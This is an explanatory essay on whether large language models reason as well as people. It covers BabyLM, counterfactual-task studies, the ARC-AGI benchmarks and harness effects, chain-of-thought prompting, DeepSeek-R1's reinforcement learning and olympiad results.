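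The comparison treats a parameter and a synapse as equivalent, but they are different things. A synapse's effect varies with its recent activity and the chemistry around it, so a single number may not be enough to describe it. Much of the brain's wiring also serves sight, balance and movement rather than general knowledge. TIME's 2023 article *Geoffrey Hinton* estimated that AI systems could have 100 trillion connections in less than five years if companies kept enlarging their models at the same rate. A model of that size would have as many connections as the brain, but this alone wouldn't tell us whether it matched the brain in other ways.

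Hinton's own experiments give better evidence, since he compared learning rules on the same kind of machine. But he compared backpropagation with his own attempts at a brain-like rule. Nobody knows what rule the brain uses, and most of the candidates may be bad guesses. In October 2026, researchers at MIT described a network of randomly connected units that organised itself with simple local rules, one of which strengthens the connection between units that are active together. It classified images about as well as networks trained by standard methods, according to Dvořák in *Mozek se organizuje sám, vědci proto učí stejnému principu i umělou inteligenci*. That is encouraging for brain-like learning, but Hinton's rules also did well on small problems and had trouble with larger ones.

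### Children learn from far less text

Another possible reason GPT-4 knows so much is that it was trained on far more text than a person reads. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) cites an estimate that a 13-year-old may have encountered only about 100 million words, while Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. The paper describes the gap between children and models as three to four orders of magnitude, but these figures differ by a factor of 150,000, or more than five orders of magnitude. (Counting words instead of tokens would lower the factor a little.) If a model knows a thousand times as much as a person after training on 150,000 times as much text, it has learned about 150 times less from each word. This comparison is very rough, since an adult has encountered more words than a 13-year-old and people also learn from what they see and do. Still, the model looks like a much worse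 learner than a person per word, even though it looks like a much better one per connection.

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests what models can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Its standard tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words, including transcripts of adults talking to children, children's books, subtitles and some Wikipedia. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains that the organisers want cheaper training methods and models similar enough to people that experiments on them might teach us about human learning. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced a new track for that year covering English, Dutch and Chinese. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), competitors may go through the text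 ten times and use as much computing power as they like, so the models are limited mainly by the shortage of text.

*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) has some of the newest scores on the 100-million-word track. Its models learn for themselves where to cut words into tokens, instead of using cuts that someone fixed beforehand. The best of them scored as follows:

| Test | What the model has to do | Score | Chance |
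|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Prefer the grammatical sentence of a pair, such as "the dogs bark" over "the dogs barks" | 78% | 50% |
| COMPS | Match a property to the right thing | 58% | 50% |
| EWoK | Tell plausible situations from implausible ones | 55% | 50% |
| Entity tracking | Work out where things are after a series of moves | 22% | 20% |

This model learned a good deal of grammar from as many words as a child encounters, but very little about the world and almost nothing about keeping track of objects. Most 13-year-olds could say which box a ball is in after someone has moved it twice. These are one team's results, and other entrants may have done better, but this model learned far less than a child does from the same number of words.

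The child has help, because she can see and handle the ball and her brain evolved over a very long time. OpenMined's *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* estimates that rerunning evolution might take more than 10⁵⁰ operations, against about 10²⁶ for a current AI model, though it adds that models inherit some of evolution's results by training on human writing. Evolution's trials should count as part of the child's data if we want to know who has done more with less, but not if we want to know whose learning rule is better, because evolution produced the child's rule. The human genome has room for only about six billion bits, far too few to set the strengths of the brain's 100 trillion connections, so children must inherit mostly a rough plan of the brain and a way of learning, not a stock of facts.

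In reply to the complaint about data, Hinton argues, as Hamilton reports, that systems like GPT-4 learn new things very quickly once trained, much as a professional physicist absorbs a new experimental result faster than a school student could. By this argument, the fair comparison is between a trained model and an educated adult, not between an untrained network and a baby. A chatbot can often pick up an invented word or an unfamiliar format from two or three examples in a message. But its weights don't change when it does this, so backpropagation isn't involved, and the new word is gone in the next conversation unless some software saves it. This shows that backpropagation can produce a quick learner, but not that backpropagation is itself quick.

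The brain and the model may be solving different problems. Someone who lives to 80 has about 2.5 billion seconds in which to learn and 100 trillion connections to learn with, or 40,000 for each second. With so little experience per connection, she benefits from learning as much as possible from each experience and has little need to pack the results tightly. A model with a trillion weights and Llama 3's training text would have 15 tokens for every weight, so it would need to pack what it learns tightly. Backpropagation may well be better than the brain at packing and worse at learning from a few examples.

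Which of these abilities matters more depends on the work. Hinton likes to compare a model to a doctor who has seen 100 million patients and would notice patterns that a doctor with a thousand patients would miss. If a disease affects one person in a million, the first doctor has seen about a hundred cases and the second has probably seen none. But if a disease is new and has only five case reports, the earlier patients help only as far as it resembles the diseases they had. A doctor who learns more from each case could then do better. Written knowledge is mostly like the rare disease, because somebody has already recorded it and the hard part is reading it all. As long as there is more text to read, pooling and backpropagation make models very good at learning from it, which is why they know so much about so many subjects.

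Neither advantage is specific to facts. The copies could average corrections that improve reasoning just as easily, if they had a signal showing which way to correct their weights. In pretraining, the next token in the text provides that signal trillions of times. Mathematical problems with known answers could provide it too, because a thousand copies could try a thousand problems, a program could mark the results, and the copies could average the resulting corrections. The signal would be much harder to get for a question such as whether a company should enter a new market, because the company can try only once, the outcome takes years to judge, and people may still disagree about it afterwards.

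## What reasoning is, and how it is tested apart from knowledge

A program can check whether a model's answer to a maths problem is right, but not whether the model worked it out or remembered it. Exams such as GPQA have the same weakness. To test Hinton's second premise, that models reason less well than people, researchers need problems that knowledge doesn't help solve.

Psychologists had the same difficulty with people. In the 1940s Raymond Cattell divided intelligence into two kinds. Fluid intelligence is the ability to see relations, reason abstractly and solve new problems without drawing on prior knowledge. Crystallised intelligence is the stock of facts and methods a person builds up through schooling and experience. An accountant uses crystallised intelligence to work out a discount in her head, but she needs fluid intelligence to beat her grandson at a card game he has just invented.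 The two kinds change differently with age. Most people get worse at unfamiliar puzzles from early adulthood, while their vocabulary keeps growing for decades. Hinton's "knowledge" is roughly crystallised intelligence, since it includes methods as well as facts, and his "reasoning" is roughly fluid intelligence.

In 2019 François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, proposed a stricter definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. Suppose two people play chess equally well, one after 50 games and the other after 5,000. Chollet would call the quick learner more intelligent. He objects to judging a system by skill alone because developers can raise its skill with enough training data. A Go program that beats every human champion has played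 millions of games against itself, and it can't play draughts. According to Semafor, he thinks most benchmarks test knowledge more than reasoning, which makes them fairly easy for models trained on vast amounts of text.

By this standard, Hinton's guess that GPT-4 reasoned at an IQ of 80 or 90 is hard to interpret. IQ tests are designed for people who have had about the same amount of practice, but a model trained on much of the web may have been trained on the test itself.

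### The Sally riddle

In a CBS interview in May 2025, Hinton gave GPT-4 a riddle: Sally has three brothers, and each brother has two sisters, so how many sisters does Sally have? GPT-4 answered two. The right answer is one, because there are two girls in the family and Sally is one of them. Hinton said he was surprised that the model still got this wrong, and he suspected that GPT-5 would get it right. After the broadcast, users reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 already answered correctly, according to Business Today's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton says he trusts OpenAI's GPT-4 chatbot* (2025).

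Those reports show very little. People had been posting versions of this riddle online as a test for chatbots since 2023, so the newer models may have trained on the answer. A model can also get to "one" by bad reasoning. Business Today gives the right number but explains it as "Sally herself", who can't be her own sister, and anyone marking only the number would miss that mistake.

A better test is to change the numbers. If Sally has seven brothers and each of them has five sisters, she has four sisters, and remembering the original riddle doesn't help. In 2024 Marianna Nezhurina and colleagues varied the numbers in a similar riddle about a girl called Alice, and found that even the best models of the time could be right with one set of numbers and wrong with another. A person who understands the riddle would get every version right, apart from occasional careless mistakes.

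### Familiar tasks with something changed

Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues had used the same idea on a larger scale in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They took eleven tasks that models did well and changed a rule in each. In one, GPT-4 had to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and you carry at nine instead of ten. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9 it is 100, because 7 + 2 makes nine, so you write 0 and carry 1, and then 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine. Other tasks swapped the knights and bishops on a chessboard or used a version of the Python programming language that numbers list items from one instead of zero.

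GPT-4 was nearly perfect at addition in base 10 and much worse in base 9. To check that it understood the new rule, the researchers also asked it simple questions, such as which number comes next, and it did much better on those. It also added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anybody uses. So its skill at addition in a given base depended partly on how often it had seen addition in that base.

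The researchers acknowledged that people are also slower and less accurate in base 9, but an adult who understands carrying can get the sums right with a pencil and enough time. GPT-4 also got a fair number of the altered problems right, which it couldn't have done by recitation alone. The experiment suggests that its method was partly general and partly tied to familiar cases, which fits Hinton's description of a model that could reason, but less well than people.

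In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did something similar with school maths in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 word problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Most models scored somewhat lower on the new versions, though GPT-4o's score hardly changed. They then added clauses that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, since small kiwis still count, but some models subtracted the five and answered 185. Such clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65%, and by about 17% for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

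Some of the smaller drops may be due to chance or to harder sums. The irrelevant clauses had a much bigger effect, but Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't test people, who are also misled by irrelevant details. Around 1980, French researchers told primary-school children how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked how old the captain was. Most of the children worked out an age from the numbers. They had learned that every number in a school problem is there to be used, and a model trained on school problems could easily learn the same. The mistake therefore doesn't show that the model reasons worse than a child, but it would still be a problem in a model meant to replace an auditor.

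Changing a few numbers in a problem may make it harder in unintended ways. To address this, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation*, had a program generate over 3,000 puzzles from 36 tasks so that they could vary one thing at a time. For the rule "move the object up", they varied the distance from 1 to 30 cells. A model that has grasped the rule should manage any distance, while one that relies on familiar examples should get worse as the distance grows. Accuracy fell as the rules became more complicated. Anthropic's Claude 3.7, the best of the models that didn't reason at length, solved about 58% of the puzzles about moving, rotating and mirroring objects, but only 2.5% of those about sorting. All 11 models failed on the hardest group, which used gravity, reflection and thermal expansion. That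 failure is harder to interpret because those puzzles require some knowledge of physics, and a test of fluid intelligence is supposed to exclude knowledge.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

Another way to keep knowledge fixed is to use one puzzle and make it bigger. In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple did this with four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes:

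2ⁿ − 1 moves

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 7 moves with 3 discs and 1,023 with 10. Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the small puzzles but failed every time from about ten discs on. As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote less reasoning, and putting the correct procedure in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning collapses beyond a certain complexity.

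Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with Claude's help and partly as a joke. He made three objections that people took seriously.

He pointed out that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles, in which a small boat has to ferry a group across under restrictions, have no solution. The researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve them. He was right, so those failures don't count against the models.

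He also argued that models ran out of room to write down their moves, but this explains less. At roughly ten tokens a move, 1,023 moves take about 10,000 tokens, and the models were allowed up to 64,000. Space becomes a problem at around 13 discs, and the models had already failed with fewer.

Finally, Lawsen asked models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, and they gave a correct one. But the program is in many textbooks, so the models could have remembered it. His result shows that they knew how to solve the puzzle, but not that they worked out the solution by reasoning.

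A better explanation for the failure at ten discs may be that small errors add up. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its chance of getting 1,023 moves right in a row is:

0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 36%

At 99% per move, the chance is about 1 in 30,000. Accuracy could therefore collapse suddenly without any sudden change in how well the model reasons. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) argue similarly in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that the length of such puzzles tests record-keeping more than reasoning, because the solution repeats a fixed pattern. Reliable record-keeping matters for a lot of work, and most people would also lose their place in a thousand moves.

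### Splitting a score into retrieval and reasoning

Instead of designing problems that need no knowledge, one can take an ordinary exam and try to work out how much of the score came from reasoning. Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, had 15 models answer each question twice. The model first answered at once, without writing any intermediate steps, and then answered again after thinking in writing. They treated the quick score as a measure of retrieval and the difference as a measure of reasoning:

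reasoning gain = slow accuracy − fast accuracy

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 7 billion parameters got 67.8% right when it answered at once and 71.8% after thinking. Thinking added 11.8 points by correcting wrong answers and removed 7.7 by spoiling right ones, for a net gain of about 4 points. The smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored lower after thinking because it spoiled more answers than it corrected.

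On average, thinking raised scores by 19 points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and 8.6 in chemistry, but slightly lowered them in history and political science. This makes sense, because reasoning can't supply a fact such as the date of a treaty. The pattern also fits Li's finding that developers can improve reasoning, but not recall, without adding parameters. Yang and colleagues found that larger models were much better at retrieval but, beyond a moderate size, hardly better at reasoning. QwQ, a reasoning model the same size as the largest Qwen, gave slightly worse quick answers but corrected 55% of its wrong first answers, compared with 34% for Qwen.

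The subtraction separates reasoning from knowledge only imperfectly. A network does much computation before it produces its first token, so a quick answer can include some reasoning. Thinking can also help a model remember, as when it lists celebrities to find the one with a given mother. A model that gets 80% of questions right in its quick answers can gain at most 20 points, however well it reasons. The correction rate avoids this limit because it counts only the questions the model first got wrong, but those questions are also the hardest.

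### What newer models do on problems without content

Arkoudas and Batzoglou avoided these problems by using proofs in formal logic. A simple problem might give "if A then B", "if B then C" and "not C", and ask for a proof of "not A". The letters stand for nothing, so a model has no facts to recall. A program checks every line of the proof, so a model can't get the right result for the wrong reason. There is no standard recipe for finding such proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested 24 models released from late 2024 onwards.

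On MATH 500, a familiar set of maths problems, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 87.6% and 91.5%. On one set of logic proofs, they scored 35%, 49% and 94% respectively. The familiar problems had not shown how much the three models differed in this kind of reasoning. The best models now do well on the basic proofs, but no model solves the hardest ones. Even top models write proofs containing a false step that they reject when researchers show it to them on its own. This suggests that they know enough logic to recognise the error but need to check their work.

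Few adults could write these proofs without a course in logic, so the proofs don't show how models compare with typical people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) makes that comparison with three tests that psychologists already use on people. In Raven's matrices, a standard measure of fluid intelligence, the test-taker works out what belongs in the empty corner of a three-by-three grid of patterns. In the card-sorting test, the rule for matching cards changes without warning. In the third test, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening any already known to be empty.

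When the researchers presented the tests as text, the best models matched or beat people on all three. On the text version of the matrices, nine people averaged 43% on the multiple-choice questions and GPT-5 got 54%. With pictures, the models did much worse, but people did better, averaging 81% on the matrices. On the box test, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 from pictures and 0.99 when the researchers added a written description. The description only repeated what the picture showed, so the model could do the reasoning but often couldn't interpret the picture. The comparison with people is rough because there were so few volunteers. But by the end of 2025, the best models' trouble with these tests seemed to come more from interpreting pictures than from reasoning.

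### ARC-AGI

Chollet designed a test to fit his definition, and its three versions are the most thorough attempt so far to measure reasoning separately from knowledge. ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, uses grids of coloured cells. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. Each task has a different rule, but all rely only on notions that small children have, such as that objects persist and that one shape can be inside another. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people take about 30 seconds per task.

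In 2020, 913 teams entered a contest on these tasks. The winning program solved about 20% of them by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Language models grew much larger over the next four years but made little progress on ARC. In 2024, the best contest entry reached 53.5% by training briefly on each task's examples before answering. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing power. The best models have since come close to a perfect score.

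ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same kind of grids but harder rules, sometimes several at once. People needed about five minutes per task. At launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported that at least two people had solved each task within two attempts, while plain language models scored 0% and reasoning models scored below 10%. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24%. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%.

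But some of this progress may come from practice. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt didn't mention ARC or colours and gave the grids only as numbers. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC's own colour code, so it had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC data. A developer can have a model invent similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, by accident or on purpose. The tasks in the private test are still new, but a model that has practised on millions of similar ones is using crystallised intelligence to solve them.

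### Games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of 135 small computer games, 110 of which are private, and its designers tried to make each game unlike existing ones. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has a few keys, usually without any hint of what they do or what counts as winning. The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. For each completed level, the score compares the number of moves with that of a typical person who completed it:

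level score = (person's moves ÷ model's moves)²

If a person needs 10 moves to finish a level and a model needs 20, the model gets 25%. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. Squaring the ratio of moves lowers the score for blind trial and error, and a cap just above the human score keeps one lucky level from dominating the total. Later levels count for more. As The Decoder points out, the score doesn't include how much thinking a model does between moves, so people and machines aren't measured on quite the same scale.

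The foundation's claim that "humans can solve 100%" of the games means that at least two people solved each game, out of about ten who tried. *VISTA* (2026) reports that the players were members of the public with no special training. They saw each game for the first time, in 90-minute sessions, and had to stop after 30 minutes on a game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. All ten people who tried r11l solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved bp35. Across the 25 games, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

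In 2025, the winning entry on an early version of the test scored 12.58%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). It was a small network that learned by trial and error, not a language model. On the full test in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, the highest of the leading language models.

To find out why models did so badly, the foundation went through 160 recorded runs by two slightly later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Its analysis, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, describes three common failures:

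- The model noticed what a key did but not what it was for. In one game Opus found that one key turned a bucket and another poured paint, but never put these together into "turn the bucket, then pour".
- It took the game for one it knew. GPT-5.5 treated a game about matching keys as Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball.
- It won a level by luck and drew the wrong lesson. Opus solved one first level in 37 moves while believing that clicking teleported its character. The next level required pushing objects, and it kept clicking.

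When a chatbot mistakes a new game for Breakout, its knowledge gets in the way of its reasoning. People make this mistake too, but a person who presses a key and sees no ball usually drops the idea quickly.

### Why GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

Six months after the launch, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games in one set-up and 99.9% in another. The set-ups use different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that shows it each new situation, controls how much of its earlier work it can see, and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model keep the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarizes a long history when space runs out.

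OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown in July how much this matters. In the official harness of the time, the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again from a record of moves and brief notes. The record also lost its oldest moves once it got too long. When OpenAI's engineers let the model keep its reasoning and summarise old moves, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

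ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much it thinks before a move:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning Astra did made little difference with the adapter but a large difference with the Standard harness, where Astra did worse with a little private reasoning than with none. Perhaps a model with its private reasoning switched off does more of its reasoning in its notes, which it keeps.

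Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft of the announcement gave the headline figure as 98.6%, while the published version gave 99.9%. It also reports that two Stanford researchers took OpenAI's shifting figures as a sign that it was rerunning tests to hunt for the best score. The two figures match the table's results for "max" and "high" effort. OpenAI did publish the higher one, but all six results in the table are above 96%, so the choice made little difference here.

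The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises reports, including TNW's own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. For comparing models with people, the adapter seems fairer to me, because the human players could remember their plans from one move to the next.

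A harness can also supply the reasoning. Researchers at Duke University wrote one with strategies for a few public games. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87 with this harness, but stayed at 0% on bp35. Most of the intelligence behind that gain came from the people who wrote the strategies. The Provider Adapter contains no strategies for these games, so this objection doesn't apply to it. Contrary to TNW's headline, the adapter alone can't explain Astra's result either, because Sol had much the same help in OpenAI's experiment and scored 38.3% on the easier public games.

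Astra's notes look quite different from the failures the foundation had found in earlier models. It reduced each game to a few symbols and rules and planned in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". With the adapter and maximum effort, it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That median is a fairly demanding standard because it counts only people who completed the level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. So Astra has overtaken the typical adult on this kind of problem, and probably most people who are good at it.

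This is the best evidence against Marcus's view that language models can't reason flexibly about unfamiliar things, but it doesn't prove that Astra fully meets Chollet's definition. Astra learned each game from very few moves, but the run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 per game, while human testers received about $13 per game plus $5 if they solved it. ARC Prize doesn't call the model a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life.

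Acquiring a skill also means getting better at the next task of the same kind. *Continual-ARC* (November 2026) tested this with another model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by letting it keep what it had learned from one task to the next. When old ARC-AGI-2 tasks came back, it used 37% less effort on them than a copy whose memory the researchers had wiped, but it used no less on new tasks. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, it used 13% less effort on old games and no less on new ones. It had kept solutions to particular problems but hadn't learned to solve new ones with less effort.

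### Does it matter how a model gets the answer?

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that scores like these show human-like reasoning. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she argues that researchers lack adequate ways of measuring machine cognition, and that AI is an "alien intelligence" that doesn't work the way human minds do. She wants researchers to borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, because those psychologists can't assume that a correct response means what it would in a human adult.

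One of her cautionary tales is about Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. In the early 1900s, he answered sums for crowds in Berlin by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans stopped tapping when he noticed a slight change in the questioner's posture, and that he couldn't answer correctly if the questioner didn't know the answer.

In 2025, Mitchell and her colleagues looked for something similar in AI by giving models simple ARC-style puzzles and asking them to state the rule as well as the answer. When the puzzles were presented as text, the best models gave about as many right answers as people did. But the models' stated rules relied more often than people's did on accidental features of the examples, such as the numbers that stood for the colours, instead of the idea the puzzle was about. Judging the models by their answers alone would therefore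 have overestimated how well they understood the puzzles.

A chatbot doesn't need to reason like people to overtake them. Chess programs beat grandmasters by searching through millions of positions, which no grandmaster does. If a model reliably solved more problems than people by a method unlike theirs, it would have overtaken them at solving those problems.

Clever Hans counts against this reply in one respect, though. He could never have overtaken his questioners, because his method worked only when one of them already knew the answer. So knowing how a system gets its answers helps predict where it will fail. A model that relies on accidental features will do well until it meets problems that lack them, and its users may not notice when that happens. Astra's results on private games are reassuring here, because it couldn't have picked up the solutions from published examples.

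The game results don't show how far the ability extends beyond such games. At its launch, Astra scored no higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis' general index, according to Live Science, and it ranked lower than Sol on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. If those two tests mostly required reasoning of the kind used in unfamiliar games, such a large improvement in the games should have raised both results.

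## How training improved reasoning after 2023, and what it added

In 2023 GPT-4 had trouble adding in base 9, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra was working out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. Much of that improvement came from having models write out their intermediate steps, having them try each problem many times, and, from 2024, training them on the attempts that succeeded.

### Writing out the steps

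A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, so to answer a ten-step problem immediately, it must fit all ten steps into one such calculation. It can instead write the steps out first, reading the earlier ones as it produces the next, much as a person works through a problem on paper. Researchers call the written steps a chain of thought.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put eight worked examples in the prompt, with every step written out, and raised a 540-billion-parameter model's score on school maths problems from 18% to 57%. Later that year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that the examples weren't necessary. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question raised another model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 18% to 79%.

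Neither team changed the models' weights, so the models could already solve these problems in some sense. Earlier prompts had hidden this ability. Any estimate of how well a model reasons, including Hinton's IQ of 80 or 90 for GPT-4, therefore depends partly on how well someone prompted it.

### Trying many times

A model picks its tokens partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Also in 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues had models write many chains of thought for each question and kept the most common final answer. This works because a question usually has only one right answer but many possible wrong ones. If a model gets a sum right 40% of the time and scatters its mistakes over dozens of other numbers, the right answer will almost always be the most common among 64 tries. But if the model gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time, voting will usually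 pick that answer and make the results worse.

Developers can also have a program or a second model choose among the answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the o1 model, gives an example from that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. A version of o1 with extra training in programming wrote many candidate programs for each of the six problems, and the rules allowed 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points, about the same as the median contestant, using a selection strategy based mainly on tests of the programs. Choosing submissions at random would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI let it submit 10,000 programs per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal, so the model could already write programs good enough for gold but couldn't pick them out.

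### Training on answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the same kind of check during training. The model tries problems with known answers, and whatever led to right answers becomes more likely next time. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning but didn't publish the details. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, did publish the method that they used at the Chinese company DeepSeek. They started from a base model, meaning one that has been through pretraining only. It had 671 billion parameters, and they trained it into a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by repeating these steps:

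1. The model writes 16 answers to one problem, each with a chain of thought followed by a final answer.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. (For programming problems, it runs the code on test cases.)
3. The training software scores each answer against the average of its group.
4. It then adjusts the weights to make every token of the above-average answers more likely and every token of the below-average ones less likely, with limits on how far the model can move.

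The score in the third step is:

score = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores 0.75 ÷ 0.43 = +1.73, and each wrong one scores −0.25 ÷ 0.43 = −0.58. If only one answer is right, it scores +3.87 and the others −0.26, so a right answer changes the weights more when right answers are rare. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

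The model also received an equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. Nobody showed the model how to reason, and nothing checked its reasoning, so it got the same reward for a lucky guess as for a proof. Each training step covered 32 problems, with about 16 answers to each, and DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million answers.

Both companies reported results on the 2024 AIME, an American exam for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999:

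| Model | One answer per problem | Most common of several answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | |
| o1 | 74% | 83% (of 64) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero before this training | 15.6% | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero after it | 77.9% | 86.7% (of 16) |

OpenAI's o1 scored 93% when it generated 1,000 answers per problem and a trained scoring function ranked them. That score would place it among the top 500 students in the country. DeepSeek's model surpassed the average entrant's score.

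As training went on, DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote longer chains of thought, in which it checked its steps and tried other approaches. While solving one equation, it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again. Guo and colleagues present this as a strategy the model developed by itself. But they acknowledge that the web pages in its pretraining text included many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and a great deal of maths and code. The model may have picked up the habit of checking its work from those pages, and the rewards may only have made it use the habit more often.

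*MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on newly released contest problems, found strong signs that the 2024 AIME questions were in models' training data. That makes the absolute scores doubtful. It matters less for DeepSeek's before-and-after comparison, since the base model had the same pretraining and still got only 15.6%. *MathArena* also found that the best models did impressively on a harder 2025 contest, which they couldn't have trained on.

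### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a much better test than the AIME, because contestants have to write full proofs and markers can give up to 7 points for each. There are six problems, spread over two days, and the contestants are all under 20. In 2024 Google scored 28 points out of 42, a silver medal, but its systems took two to three days over the four problems they solved. Companies have claimed higher scores since then, on very different authority:

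| Year | System | Score | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think | 35 | The IMO's president |
| 2025 | An experimental OpenAI model | 35 | Three former medallists who marked the proofs for OpenAI |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | The company, which says the IMO's organisers graded it |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 | The company |

Google's score has the best support. Dawn (2025) quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming it and saying that the graders found most of the solutions easy to follow. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Gemini Deep Think worked entirely in ordinary language and within the contest's 4.5-hour limit. Profit's *Google and OpenAI AI models reach gold level scores at math olympiad* reports that OpenAI didn't formally enter.

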